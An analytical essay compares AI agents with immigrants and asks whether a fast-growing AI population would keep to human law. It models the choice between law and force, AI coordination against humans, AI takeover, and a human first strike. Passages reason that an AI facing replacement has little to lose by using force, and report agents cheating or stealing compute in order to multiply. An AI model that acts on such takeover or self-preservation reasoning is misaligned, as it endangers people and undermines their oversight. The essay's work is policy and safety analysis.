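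Babies have parents who can vote, sue and fight to protect them. Adults also have reason to protect helpless people because every adult was once a baby and any adult could fall into a coma. AIs have no human children and will never fall into a coma, so their protection of people would have to rest mostly on something like affection.

Assadi told AXRP that AIs will probably love humans somewhat as humans love dogs, at least at first, because Claude already does. Filan replied that Claude's attitude is poor evidence about Grok or Gemini, and Assadi, rightly, did not want his argument to rely on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they note that the few legal protections animals have follow human values and tastes. As a result, dogs do fairly well and pigs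 do badly, though pigs are no less intelligent.

### What a strong party will accept

A simple condition shows how strength affects the choice between keeping the law and fighting. Let *V* be all the wealth at stake, *p* a party's chance of winning a fight for it, and *c* what the fight would cost that party. If it fights, it gets *V* with probability *p* and pays *c* whether it wins or loses. It therefore does better to keep to the law if its lawful share is at least

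*pV* − *c*

With *V* at 100, the results are:

| Chance of winning (*p*) | Cost of fighting (*c*) | Smallest share it accepts | Most that others can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 79 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 2 |

A lone immigrant has almost no chance of beating a modern state. For her, *pV* − *c* is below zero, so she is better off obeying the law, however little she owns. This may be part of why immigrants from poor countries mostly obeyed the law even though many never caught up with natives.

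An AI agent today owns nothing, so its lawful share is zero. If fighting would cost it 20, it does better to obey the law only if its chance of winning is 20 percent or less. If it lawfully owned 30, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. This supports letting agents own property, as Barnett and Assadi propose. But property rights cannot make up for a very large gap in strength. In the last row, an AI that already owned 90 would still do better to fight for the rest.

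Barnett's argument that rational parties prefer a bargain to a war holds even here. Suppose that people also lose 1 by fighting. With a 1 percent chance of winning, they expect 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 0 from a war, so they would accept any terms. The AI would accept 98 or more. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war if the AI gets between 98 and 100, which leaves people with at most 2.

People could keep more of the wealth if fighting cost their opponent more. For them to keep half against an opponent with a 99 percent chance of winning, the fight would have to cost that opponent 49 percent of the wealth. Lost trade, sabotage and the fear of being expropriated next would all count towards this cost. In the AXRP interview, Assadi pointed out that insurgents often inflict serious losses on armies they cannot defeat. Filan added that the more valuable things AIs have, the more people could destroy,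 though AIs might also be much better at guarding them.

The condition also assumes that a party cares only about its expected wealth. An agent that dislikes risk, respects the law for its own sake or is fond of people would accept less wealth.

### Would AIs be one side?

The result of this calculation depends on who is fighting. A single agent among millions has almost no chance against everyone else, but all AIs together might be nearly certain to win.

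Barnett doubts that AIs would ever all fight on the same side. In a January 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he compared AIs to clever people, who could probably defeat everyone else if they united but don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain by forming one. He expects conflicts over power to divide the world along other lines, with AIs on several sides.

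He drew three conclusions from this:

- We should not treat many AIs as a single agent, even if they are copies of one model. He criticised a well-known takeover story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for using the name "Alex" both for one copy and for all of them together.
- AIs would find a violent plot as hard to organise as people do, because anyone they ask to join might report them.
- An AI trained to catch other AIs deceiving people has no strong reason to change sides, since it need not think of itself as one of "the AIs".

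If a plot needs 100 AIs and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the plot has only a 13 percent chance of staying secret. But copies of one model may not decide independently. If they all reason alike, a plotter who has won over one has probably won over the rest.

The evidence on copies is mixed. The agents in the DeepMind experiment all ran on one model, yet some cheated and others resisted, which supports Barnett. But Vaid's agents readily imitated a teammate's cheating. Neither case was a test of whether agents would unite against people.

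Clever people are also an imperfect comparison. Unlike AIs, they have parents, spouses and children of ordinary intelligence. No law singles them out, whereas several American states have already passed laws that exclude AIs as a class from legal personhood. A commenter called Nick K. thought Barnett was also assuming that many AIs would be reliably on people's side. Without such AIs, the result could look much the same to us as a united front, even if AIs didn't form one.

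A commenter on Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* thinks that AIs with different aims would still find it natural to gang up on humans, as European colonisers did on native peoples while fighting each other. Humans and most AIs could also ally against one remaining AI, but the allies would wonder which of them would be the next target. AIs attacking only humans would not have this worry if they saw humans as a separate class.

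An attack on people can succeed without the other AIs joining it. Suppose there are ten equally strong groups of AIs, people add almost nothing to either side, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. One group wants to seize property worth 100 from people, and fighting would cost it 20. If the other nine groups defend people, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of winning and expects to lose 10 overall, so it leaves people alone. If the other nine stand aside, it is almost certain to win. Barnett's case against a united front therefore leaves open the most important question, whether any strong AI would take people's side.

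The same difficulty applies to Assadi's example of an ice-cream seller, who is safe from Amazon because courts and police would defend him. In the AXRP interview, Assadi generalized from this example that the weaker party keeps whatever rights it can understand, provided that both parties started under the same property system. On this view, AIs could build arrangements far beyond our understanding while leaving our simpler rights in place.

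AIs could settle into human law and markets, but they might have no reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to trust each other in ways that people can't share. AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly honest, or build a new AI together to serve their joint interests. Humans couldn't safely join in, because we couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat us. An AI that took human property would not seem like a thief to other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hen does not seem like a thief to other farmers. Filan thought the most plausible new method was for AIs to run accurate simulations of each other. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, and said he would like to test a possible business partner in a thousand scenarios before trusting him with money. He thought digital copies of people could take part too.

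Assadi replies that neural networks are too opaque for this. That is a good reply for now, but researchers are working to make them less opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that AIs will cooperate this well. They say it is hard to predict whether there will be one dominant AI or many, and they object mainly to a plan that relies on AIs failing to cooperate.

They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board marked with options. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the real power. This is surely right about mice, but mice can't object or seek legal help, so a child who inherits a company is a fairer comparison. She can't run the company or defend it, but she usually gets to keep it, because the court is again stronger than her guardian and willing to punish theft.

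### Conquerors and the conquered

Yudkowsky and Soares add that people did not respect the property of other human cultures until fairly recently. Assadi thinks such claims are exaggerated. In his reading, conquerors seldom took everything, and they took the most where the gap in sophistication was widest and the two sides shared no law.

Harari's example was Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who lacked the soldiers to hold off the Picts and the Scots. As Digital Watch summarises the story, he invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries, who helped him, decided they liked the country and took it over. Historians treat the story with caution. The earliest account is by Gildas, a sixth-century British monk, and many of the familiar details come from later writers. Archaeology and ancient DNA suggest that the migration lasted for generations and involved much intermarriage, which the story leaves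 out.

In Gildas's version, the mercenaries complained that their rations were too small and threatened to plunder the island unless they got more. The condition above predicts this, because their chance of winning had gone up and their old share was no longer enough to keep them loyal. Whether or not it happened, the story is a better warning against giving AIs the work of soldiers and police than against hiring them as clerks.

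British rule in India supports Assadi's view that conquerors often leave property alone. He notes that some Indian royal houses, such as Hyderabad's, kept their lands until 1948, after the British had left. In Mexico, he says, Aztec royals similarly became Spanish nobles because familiar rulers made the country easier to run. He also says that when the Mongols conquered China, they planned to kill the population and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

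In all three cases the conquerors still needed the conquered to govern or to pay taxes, and AIs might not need people for either. But a weak side can sometimes improve its terms, as happened in India. In the 1840s and 1850s the British annexed several Indian states, some of them because a ruler had died without a son of his own. Many Indians rebelled in 1857. The British crushed the rebellion, but it had made further annexation riskier, and the Crown then promised to respect the remaining princes' rights and stopped annexing states on such grounds.

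Tasmania is the worst case, and Assadi calls it the most plausible example of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he accepts a disputed theory that its small population gradually lost most of its technology. He thinks the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. Settlers killed many Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century, and the colonial government removed most of the survivors to a settlement on a smaller island, where most of them died. Tasmanian Aboriginal people today descend from the few who survived.

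Assadi is right that the gap in power was enormous and that the two sides did not start out under the same property system, but he is wrong about negotiation. From 1830 the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the remaining bands, and he persuaded many of them to leave. The colony also claimed to have one law for everybody. Its governor put up picture boards showing that a settler who killed a Tasmanian would hang, as would a Tasmanian who killed a settler. But as far as the records show, the authorities never tried a settler for killing a Tasmanian. Tasmanians had no vote and no allies in the colony who could make the government keep its word.

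The Cherokees came much closer to integration. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming so that the government could acquire much of their land in a half-forced sale. He thought this kind of farming would need far less land (perhaps a tenth, by Assadi's estimate). The Cherokees did take it up, and adopted a system of government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and drove them west.

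Assadi, who says he is no expert on this history, argues that the removal was not even in America's interest, because other tribes learned that American promises were worthless and the wars that followed cost more. He may be right about the country as a whole, but the seizure could still have benefited the Georgians who got the land, since they mostly did not fight those wars. AIs that took human property might likewise leave other AIs to suffer most of the consequences. Jefferson's milder policy is hardly reassuring either, since the Cherokees would have lost most of their land under it too.

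White Americans were divided over removal. The law that authorised it passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only a few votes, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did not enforce it.

Assadi guesses from these histories that people will be safer if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work with humans in mixed organisations, and in more danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears suddenly. Tasmania fits this guess well, but the Cherokees are a poor fit because they had dealt with the United States for decades and knew its law well enough to win in its highest court. They still lost their land because nobody with an army would enforce the judgment.

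## Numbers and speed

The settlers who took the Cherokees' land outnumbered them and also had an army. Georgia's population more than tripled between 1800 and 1830. The computing power available for running AI agents has recently grown by a larger factor in a single year. Immigrants and children have settled into societies that changed much more slowly, so their record may be a poor guide to agents whose numbers keep multiplying.

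### Births, arrivals and new chips

The United States has about 342 million people. Each year, Americans have roughly 3.6 million babies, equal to 1.1 percent of the population, and about a million immigrants become permanent residents, or 0.3 percent. In 1907, a record year under the old open border, nearly 1.3 million people arrived, or 1.5 percent of the population at the time. Israel had an unusually fast inflow in 1990, equal to more than 4 percent of its population.

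*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents new AI chips could run. Scarce high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so Li and Bye started with the memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 to 2027. They calculated how many chips that memory would allow and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the best current models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

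Some rough arithmetic makes these figures comparable with immigration:

- Over three years, 33 to 171 million agents is 11 to 57 million a year.
- About 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That share would run 8 to 41 million new agents a year, or 2 to 12 percent of the population.
- Developers also need chips for training and experiments. If only a fifth of the computing power runs agents for paying customers, as Li and Bye assume in a cautious estimate of revenue, the inflow is 0.5 to 2.4 percent.

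On the cautious assumption, agents are arriving about as fast as babies and immigrants do, but the inflow of agents is growing faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Three more years at that rate would multiply the inflow by about 16, to between 7 and 37 percent of the population a year.

The stock of AI chips has grown and become better suited to agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how many agents all the AI chips sold so far could serve at once. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of the gain came from one generation of Nvidia chips, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By the same measure, Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the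 capacity of its older H200. The next step up should bring only a 2.2-fold gain, so Epoch AI expects growth to slow. When Epoch AI checked the measure on a real model, a GB300 did only about half as much work as predicted.

Better software also lets the same chips run more agents of a given quality. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying this by the growth in chips would double-count some of the improvement, because better chips are one reason for the fall in cost.

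### What counts as one agent?

Li and Bye count an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Such an agent works nights and weekends, so they also express their range as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. These figures are four times their agent counts only because they measure hours worked instead of sessions.

Other choices make much more difference. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried to convert OpenAI's output into human workers. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. The answer then depended on what a person's working day is worth:

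| Method | Workers |
|---|---|
| Compare computing power with that of a human brain | About 100,000 |
| Compare tokens used on software tasks that take people an hour | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Compare tokens with the speed of human thought | About 80 million |

Epoch AI combined the last two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The 7 million figure applies only to tasks that AI can do. The models have improved greatly since then. But in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

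Speed complicates the count further. The *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. We could count these as a million thinkers or, adjusting for speed, as 50 million.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems with enough agency, personality and intelligence to be candidates for moral concern. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, but the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude.

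The right unit for counting agents depends on whether we are studying wages, elections or peace. Wages depend on hours of work, elections on the number of legal persons, and peace on how many separate decisions the agents make. If a million copies of a model reason alike about whether to obey a law, they resemble one person with a million pairs of hands more than a million immigrants. A million sessions that book flights for their users have no purposes of their own, so they aren't newcomers in the relevant sense. The estimates above are therefore best read as upper limits on the number of newcomers if developers built agents with lasting goals and set them free.

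### How many newcomers can a country absorb?

People earn much more when they move to a rich country. Workers from 42 developing countries earn about $15,000 a year more in the United States than similar workers at home, who make about $5,000. Some economists, such as Garett Jones, nonetheless fear that enough migrants from poor countries would bring habits and institutions that made everybody in the rich country less productive.

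Clemens and Pritchett (2016), in *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions*, built a model to find the rate of migration at which this damage would outweigh the gains. It depends on three quantities:

- **Transmission** (*τ*) is the fraction of the home country's low productivity that each migrant brings along.
- **Assimilation** (*a*) is the share of unassimilated migrants who become as productive as natives each year.
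- **Congestion** (*c*) is the extent to which transmission and assimilation get worse as unassimilated migrants become more numerous.

If the rich country's productivity is *A*, the poor country's is *B*, and *φ* is the unassimilated share of the rich country's workers, then migration lowers the rich country's productivity to:

*A* − (*A* − *B*) × *τφ* / (1 − *cφ*)

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and migrants bring half of the difference with them. When a fifth of workers are unassimilated, productivity falls to 92 without congestion and to 90 if *c* is 1. When half are unassimilated, it falls to 80 and 60 respectively. Congestion therefore lowers productivity by only 2 points in the first case but by 20 in the second, so a country could take in newcomers for years without trouble and still learn little about what a much larger inflow would do.

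The immigration economist George Borjas calculated that a world without migration barriers would be $40 trillion richer if migrants brought none of their home countries' low productivity with them. The gain would fall to $8.8 trillion if they brought half of it, and would become a loss if they brought three quarters. Clemens and Pritchett object that he gives no evidence that migrants bring any. The economist Paul Collier fears a spiral in which migrants attract more migrants and larger migrant communities assimilate more slowly. Clemens and Pritchett reply that he gives no evidence about where the spiral would begin.

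Clemens and Pritchett accept that some volume and speed of migration would do harm, but conclude that it would have to be orders of magnitude faster than any migration we now see. They therefore favour looser restrictions, though not open borders. Their conclusion is reassuring about human migration, but it depends on people moving slowly. If the number of AI agents grows several-fold a year, they could arrive at rates that no study of human migration covers.

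The model also has to be adapted for agents, which don't come from a poor country and may be more productive than natives. They might instead transmit a weaker attachment to promises or property. Economists have tried to measure trust among immigrants' descendants, but nobody has done the equivalent for agents. There is already a little evidence of something like congestion. Vaid's agents cheated far more when they could see that a teammate had got away with it, so agents that work mostly with other agents may be slower to take up human norms.

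### Inflow against assimilation

A simpler calculation leaves productivity out and follows only the number of people who have yet to settle in. Let *m* be the year's newcomers as a share of the population, and let *a* be the assimilation rate, as before. If both stay constant, the unassimilated share eventually settles at:

*m* / (*a* + *m*)

With an inflow of 1 percent and an assimilation rate of 4 percent, the unassimilated share stays steady at 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 percent. For example, in a town of 100 people, 20 of them unassimilated, 0.8 of the 20 settle in during the year and one newcomer arrives. That leaves 20.2 unassimilated people out of 101, which is still 20 percent.

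Clemens and Pritchett use the shortcut *m*/*a*, which leaves out the newcomers' effect on population size and so gives 25 percent here. The two formulas nearly agree when inflows are small, but at an inflow of 5 percent the shortcut gives an impossible 125 percent.

| Yearly inflow | Comparable to | Unassimilated share in the long run, if 4% settle in each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | New permanent residents in the United States today | 7% |
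| 1.5% | Arrivals in the United States in 1907 | 27% |
| 4% | Israel in 1990 | 50% |
| 100% | Newcomers who double the population every year | 96% |

The unassimilated share approaches these levels slowly. In the example with a 20 percent limit, a country that started with no unassimilated people would take about 14 years to reach 10 percent. Israel's peak inflow lasted only about two years, so its unassimilated share never came near 50 percent. A high share isn't necessarily a disaster, since more than a fifth of Americans are under 18 and most of them are still learning how to be adults.

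Now suppose a country has 100 million natives and 1 million newcomers, and the number of newcomers doubles every year. The additional newcomers all arrive unassimilated, and each year 4 percent of the unassimilated settle in.

| Year | Newcomers | Unassimilated share of everyone | Natives' share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1% | 99% |
| 3 | 8 million | 7% | 93% |
| 5 | 32 million | 23% | 76% |
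| 7 | 128 million | 54% | 44% |
| 10 | 1,024 million | 88% | 9% |

For the first three years this looks like ordinary immigration, and anyone judging the policy by its results would probably call it a success. Four years later most of the country is unassimilated. Even if half of the unassimilated newcomers settled in each year, they would still make up two thirds of the population in the long run. To hold their share at 20 percent, assimilation would have to be four times as fast as the inflow, so newcomers would need to settle in after about four months on average, compared with 25 years at a human rate of 4 percent a year.

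### Copies of an agent that has settled in

The doubling example assumes that every newcomer has to learn to follow the law from scratch. This is true of immigrants and babies, but a copy of an agent that already follows the law will probably follow it too.

Suppose that all AIs copy themselves at the same rate, whether or not they have assimilated, and that each copy is exactly as assimilated as its original. Copying then doesn't change the unassimilated share of the AI population. Assimilation reduces that share in proportion to *e*^(−*at*), where *a* is the assimilation rate and *t* is the time in years. At an assimilation rate of 4 percent, the share halves in 17 years, however fast the agents multiply. At a rate of 100 percent, it falls to 37 percent of its starting level after one year and to 5 percent after three.

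This is the best answer to the table above, and it makes the rapid growth of AI much less alarming than equally rapid immigration would be. But if the number of people stays roughly constant while the AIs multiply, the human share of the population falls towards zero whether or not the AIs are settled. People would then be a tiny minority in a society of law-abiding machines, which is what Hanson had in mind when he compared humanity to retirees abroad.

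The answer also assumes that all AIs copy at the same rate. If unassimilated agents copy faster than settled ones, and the difference in yearly growth rates, *d*, is greater than *a*, the unassimilated share of the AI population tends towards 1 − *a*/*d* instead of zero. With *d* at 10 percent and *a* at 4 percent, that is 60 percent. An agent that steals computing power and pays no tax might well copy itself faster than an honest one, but customers will pay for more copies of an agent they trust. Much of what police and regulators could do for integration is therefore to stop dishonest agents from multiplying faster than honest ones.

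A copy also doesn't inherit everything that kept the original honest. It can have the same habits and memories, but copying an agent doesn't copy its savings. If an agent with $100,000 makes 99 copies and splits its money equally among all 100, each has $1,000, too little for a fine to deter much fraud. The copies also share the original's reputation, so the risk of damaging it deters each of them less, especially if courts can't tell which copy did what.

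Developers also train new models every few months, and a new model may have picked up different values in training, so assimilation starts again. If a model stays in use for six months and 4 percent of unassimilated agents assimilate each year, only 2 percent will have assimilated before the next model replaces them. Almost all assimilation would therefore have to happen during training. A developer could try to train each model on the good conduct of the last, but would still have to check whether this worked, using tests that METR's reviewers did not trust to rule out serious misalignment.

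### Why a declining side might strike first

Barnett relied on James Fearon's argument that rational parties do better to bargain than to fight. But Fearon's 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, also describes what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which the parties can't reach a bargain that will last. Suppose one side is getting stronger. It would promise to treat the other side well forever, but once it is strong it will do better to break the promise, and no court can stop it. The declining side knows this, so it may prefer to fight while it can still win.

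Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and found the same mechanism behind several apparently different explanations of war. A large, rapid shift in power leads to fighting when the shift is worth more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

The numbers used earlier for the choice between law and force illustrate this. Suppose the wealth at stake is 100 and a fight would cost each side 20. People have a 90 percent chance of beating the AIs today, so they can expect 90 − 20 = 70 from fighting now. If they wait until their chance falls to 10 percent, the AIs could expect 70 from a fight and would accept no less. People could then keep at most 30, so they do better to fight now.

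| People's chance of winning if they wait | Most they could keep by waiting | Value of fighting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 70 | Wait |
| 50% | 70 | 70 | Equal |
| 10% | 30 | 70 | Strike |

In general, if people's chance of winning falls from *p* to *q*, the wealth at stake is *V*, and the costs of fighting are *c* for people and *k* for the AIs, people do better to strike when:

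(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c* + *k*

At today's odds, the AIs could expect to gain 10 from this war and lose 20 fighting it, so they would rather promise people 80 and keep 20. Both sides would gain if the promise held. But once the AIs had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could expect 70 from breaking the promise and fighting.

For people, striking first could mean a ban, or shutting down data centres while their owners can still do so. Both sides would lose much less than in a war, which makes striking first more tempting. If each side lost only 2, an expected shift of 5 percentage points would be reason enough to strike. But people also have many reasons to hold back. They disagree about whether AIs will become stronger than humans, the owners of the data centres make money from them, and a country that shut its own down might fall behind another that didn't.

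An individual AI can be on the declining side too, even while AIs as a whole are rising. If its maker will replace it in six months, its chance of getting what it wants by force may be small now and zero afterwards. An agent that expects deletion also has little to lose by trying. People could promise to pay it or preserve its weights in return for good behaviour, but here they are the ones who can't bind themselves, since they could break the promise after replacing it. Rights that are hard to repeal would help, and so would a record of developers keeping promises when they no longer needed to.

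A developer can try to train an AI to keep its promises after it becomes powerful, whereas a country can't make its rival's future leaders honest. This would reassure people only if they could check that the training had succeeded, which is hard while neural networks remain so opaque.

A slower shift in power can reduce the risk of war, but it doesn't always. If people's chance of winning fell by 20 points at a time, no single drop would justify a war in which the two sides together lose the equivalent of 40 points. But people who foresaw the whole decline might compare today's odds with the final ones and still see a reason to fight. Waiting makes sense for them only if they gain something along the way that the AIs can't easily take back, such as reliable tests of the AIs' honesty.

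### Wages and votes

In his Quillette essay, Hanson argued that because AIs can multiply easily, competition would keep their wages near subsistence, which for an AI is the cost of the computing power and electricity it runs on. As long as an agent earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by running another. Human populations can also grow in response to high wages, but only over generations.

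Hanson concluded from this that people would lose little if AIs revolted and took only their own freedom, because an AI that earns just enough to pay for itself isn't worth much to its owner. People could do well by owning other things instead.

The same argument also counts against the hope that property will give AIs a reason to obey the law. An agent on a subsistence wage can't save, so it has no property to worry about and nothing for a court to take. Many immigrants, by contrast, saved enough to buy a house or send money home. Agents could become rich if they owned some of the chips they run on, since the owners of scarce chips earn whatever the agents don't. But agents couldn't buy chips on a subsistence wage, so they would need another way to acquire them.

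Copying agents would cause a bigger problem for voting than for wages. If a town of 20,000 voters gave every resident agent a vote, and an agent cost $1 an hour to run, anyone with $20,001 could run enough agents to outvote the whole town in an hour-long ballot. A human group that tries to win elections by having more children has to wait 18 years for them to vote, and immigrants usually have to live in a country for years before they can vote.

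Hanson's 2009 worry that newcomers could vote to repeal the law is therefore far more serious for agents than for immigrants. In the same essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he added that people might prefer robots to vote like most voters, if they can vote at all. But that would require robots to share most voters' political values.

Legislators could avoid the problem in several ways. They could give agents property and contract rights without votes, as Salib and Goldstein propose. They could also give all agents together a fixed share of the vote, so that making more copies wouldn't increase it. Companies already count votes by shares instead of by person, which makes copying useless but gives power to the wealthy. None of these rules would stop agents from influencing how people vote. People would also have to keep the rules in force against newcomers who might by then do most of the country's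 work.

### Slow and fast progress

Faster AI progress makes each of these problems worse. In the AI 2027 forecast, the million fast-thinking copies would use only 6 percent of the leading company's computing power. They would do AI research, so the next models would arrive even sooner. If that happened, power could shift between one bargain and the next, before courts had settled who could sue an agent.

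The transition could also be slower. *Economic impact of AI* summarises a July 2026 argument by the economist Phil Trammell that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results may hold back even millions of automated researchers. Chips are another limit, because a company can copy a model in minutes but needs more memory to run the copies. A slow transition would suit Assadi's proposal, since AIs could come to depend on the property system before they were able to do without it.

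However, "slow" means something different for AI agents than for immigrants. A group that starts at 1 percent of the size of the native population and doubles every year equals it in less than seven years. This takes five years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales of AI computing power, and three at last year's growth in capacity for agents. A human minority that started at the same 1 percent and grew 3 percent a year faster than the majority would need about 156 years. Immigrants to Switzerland used to wait twelve years before applying for citizenship. In that time, one agent that doubled every year would become 4,096 agents.
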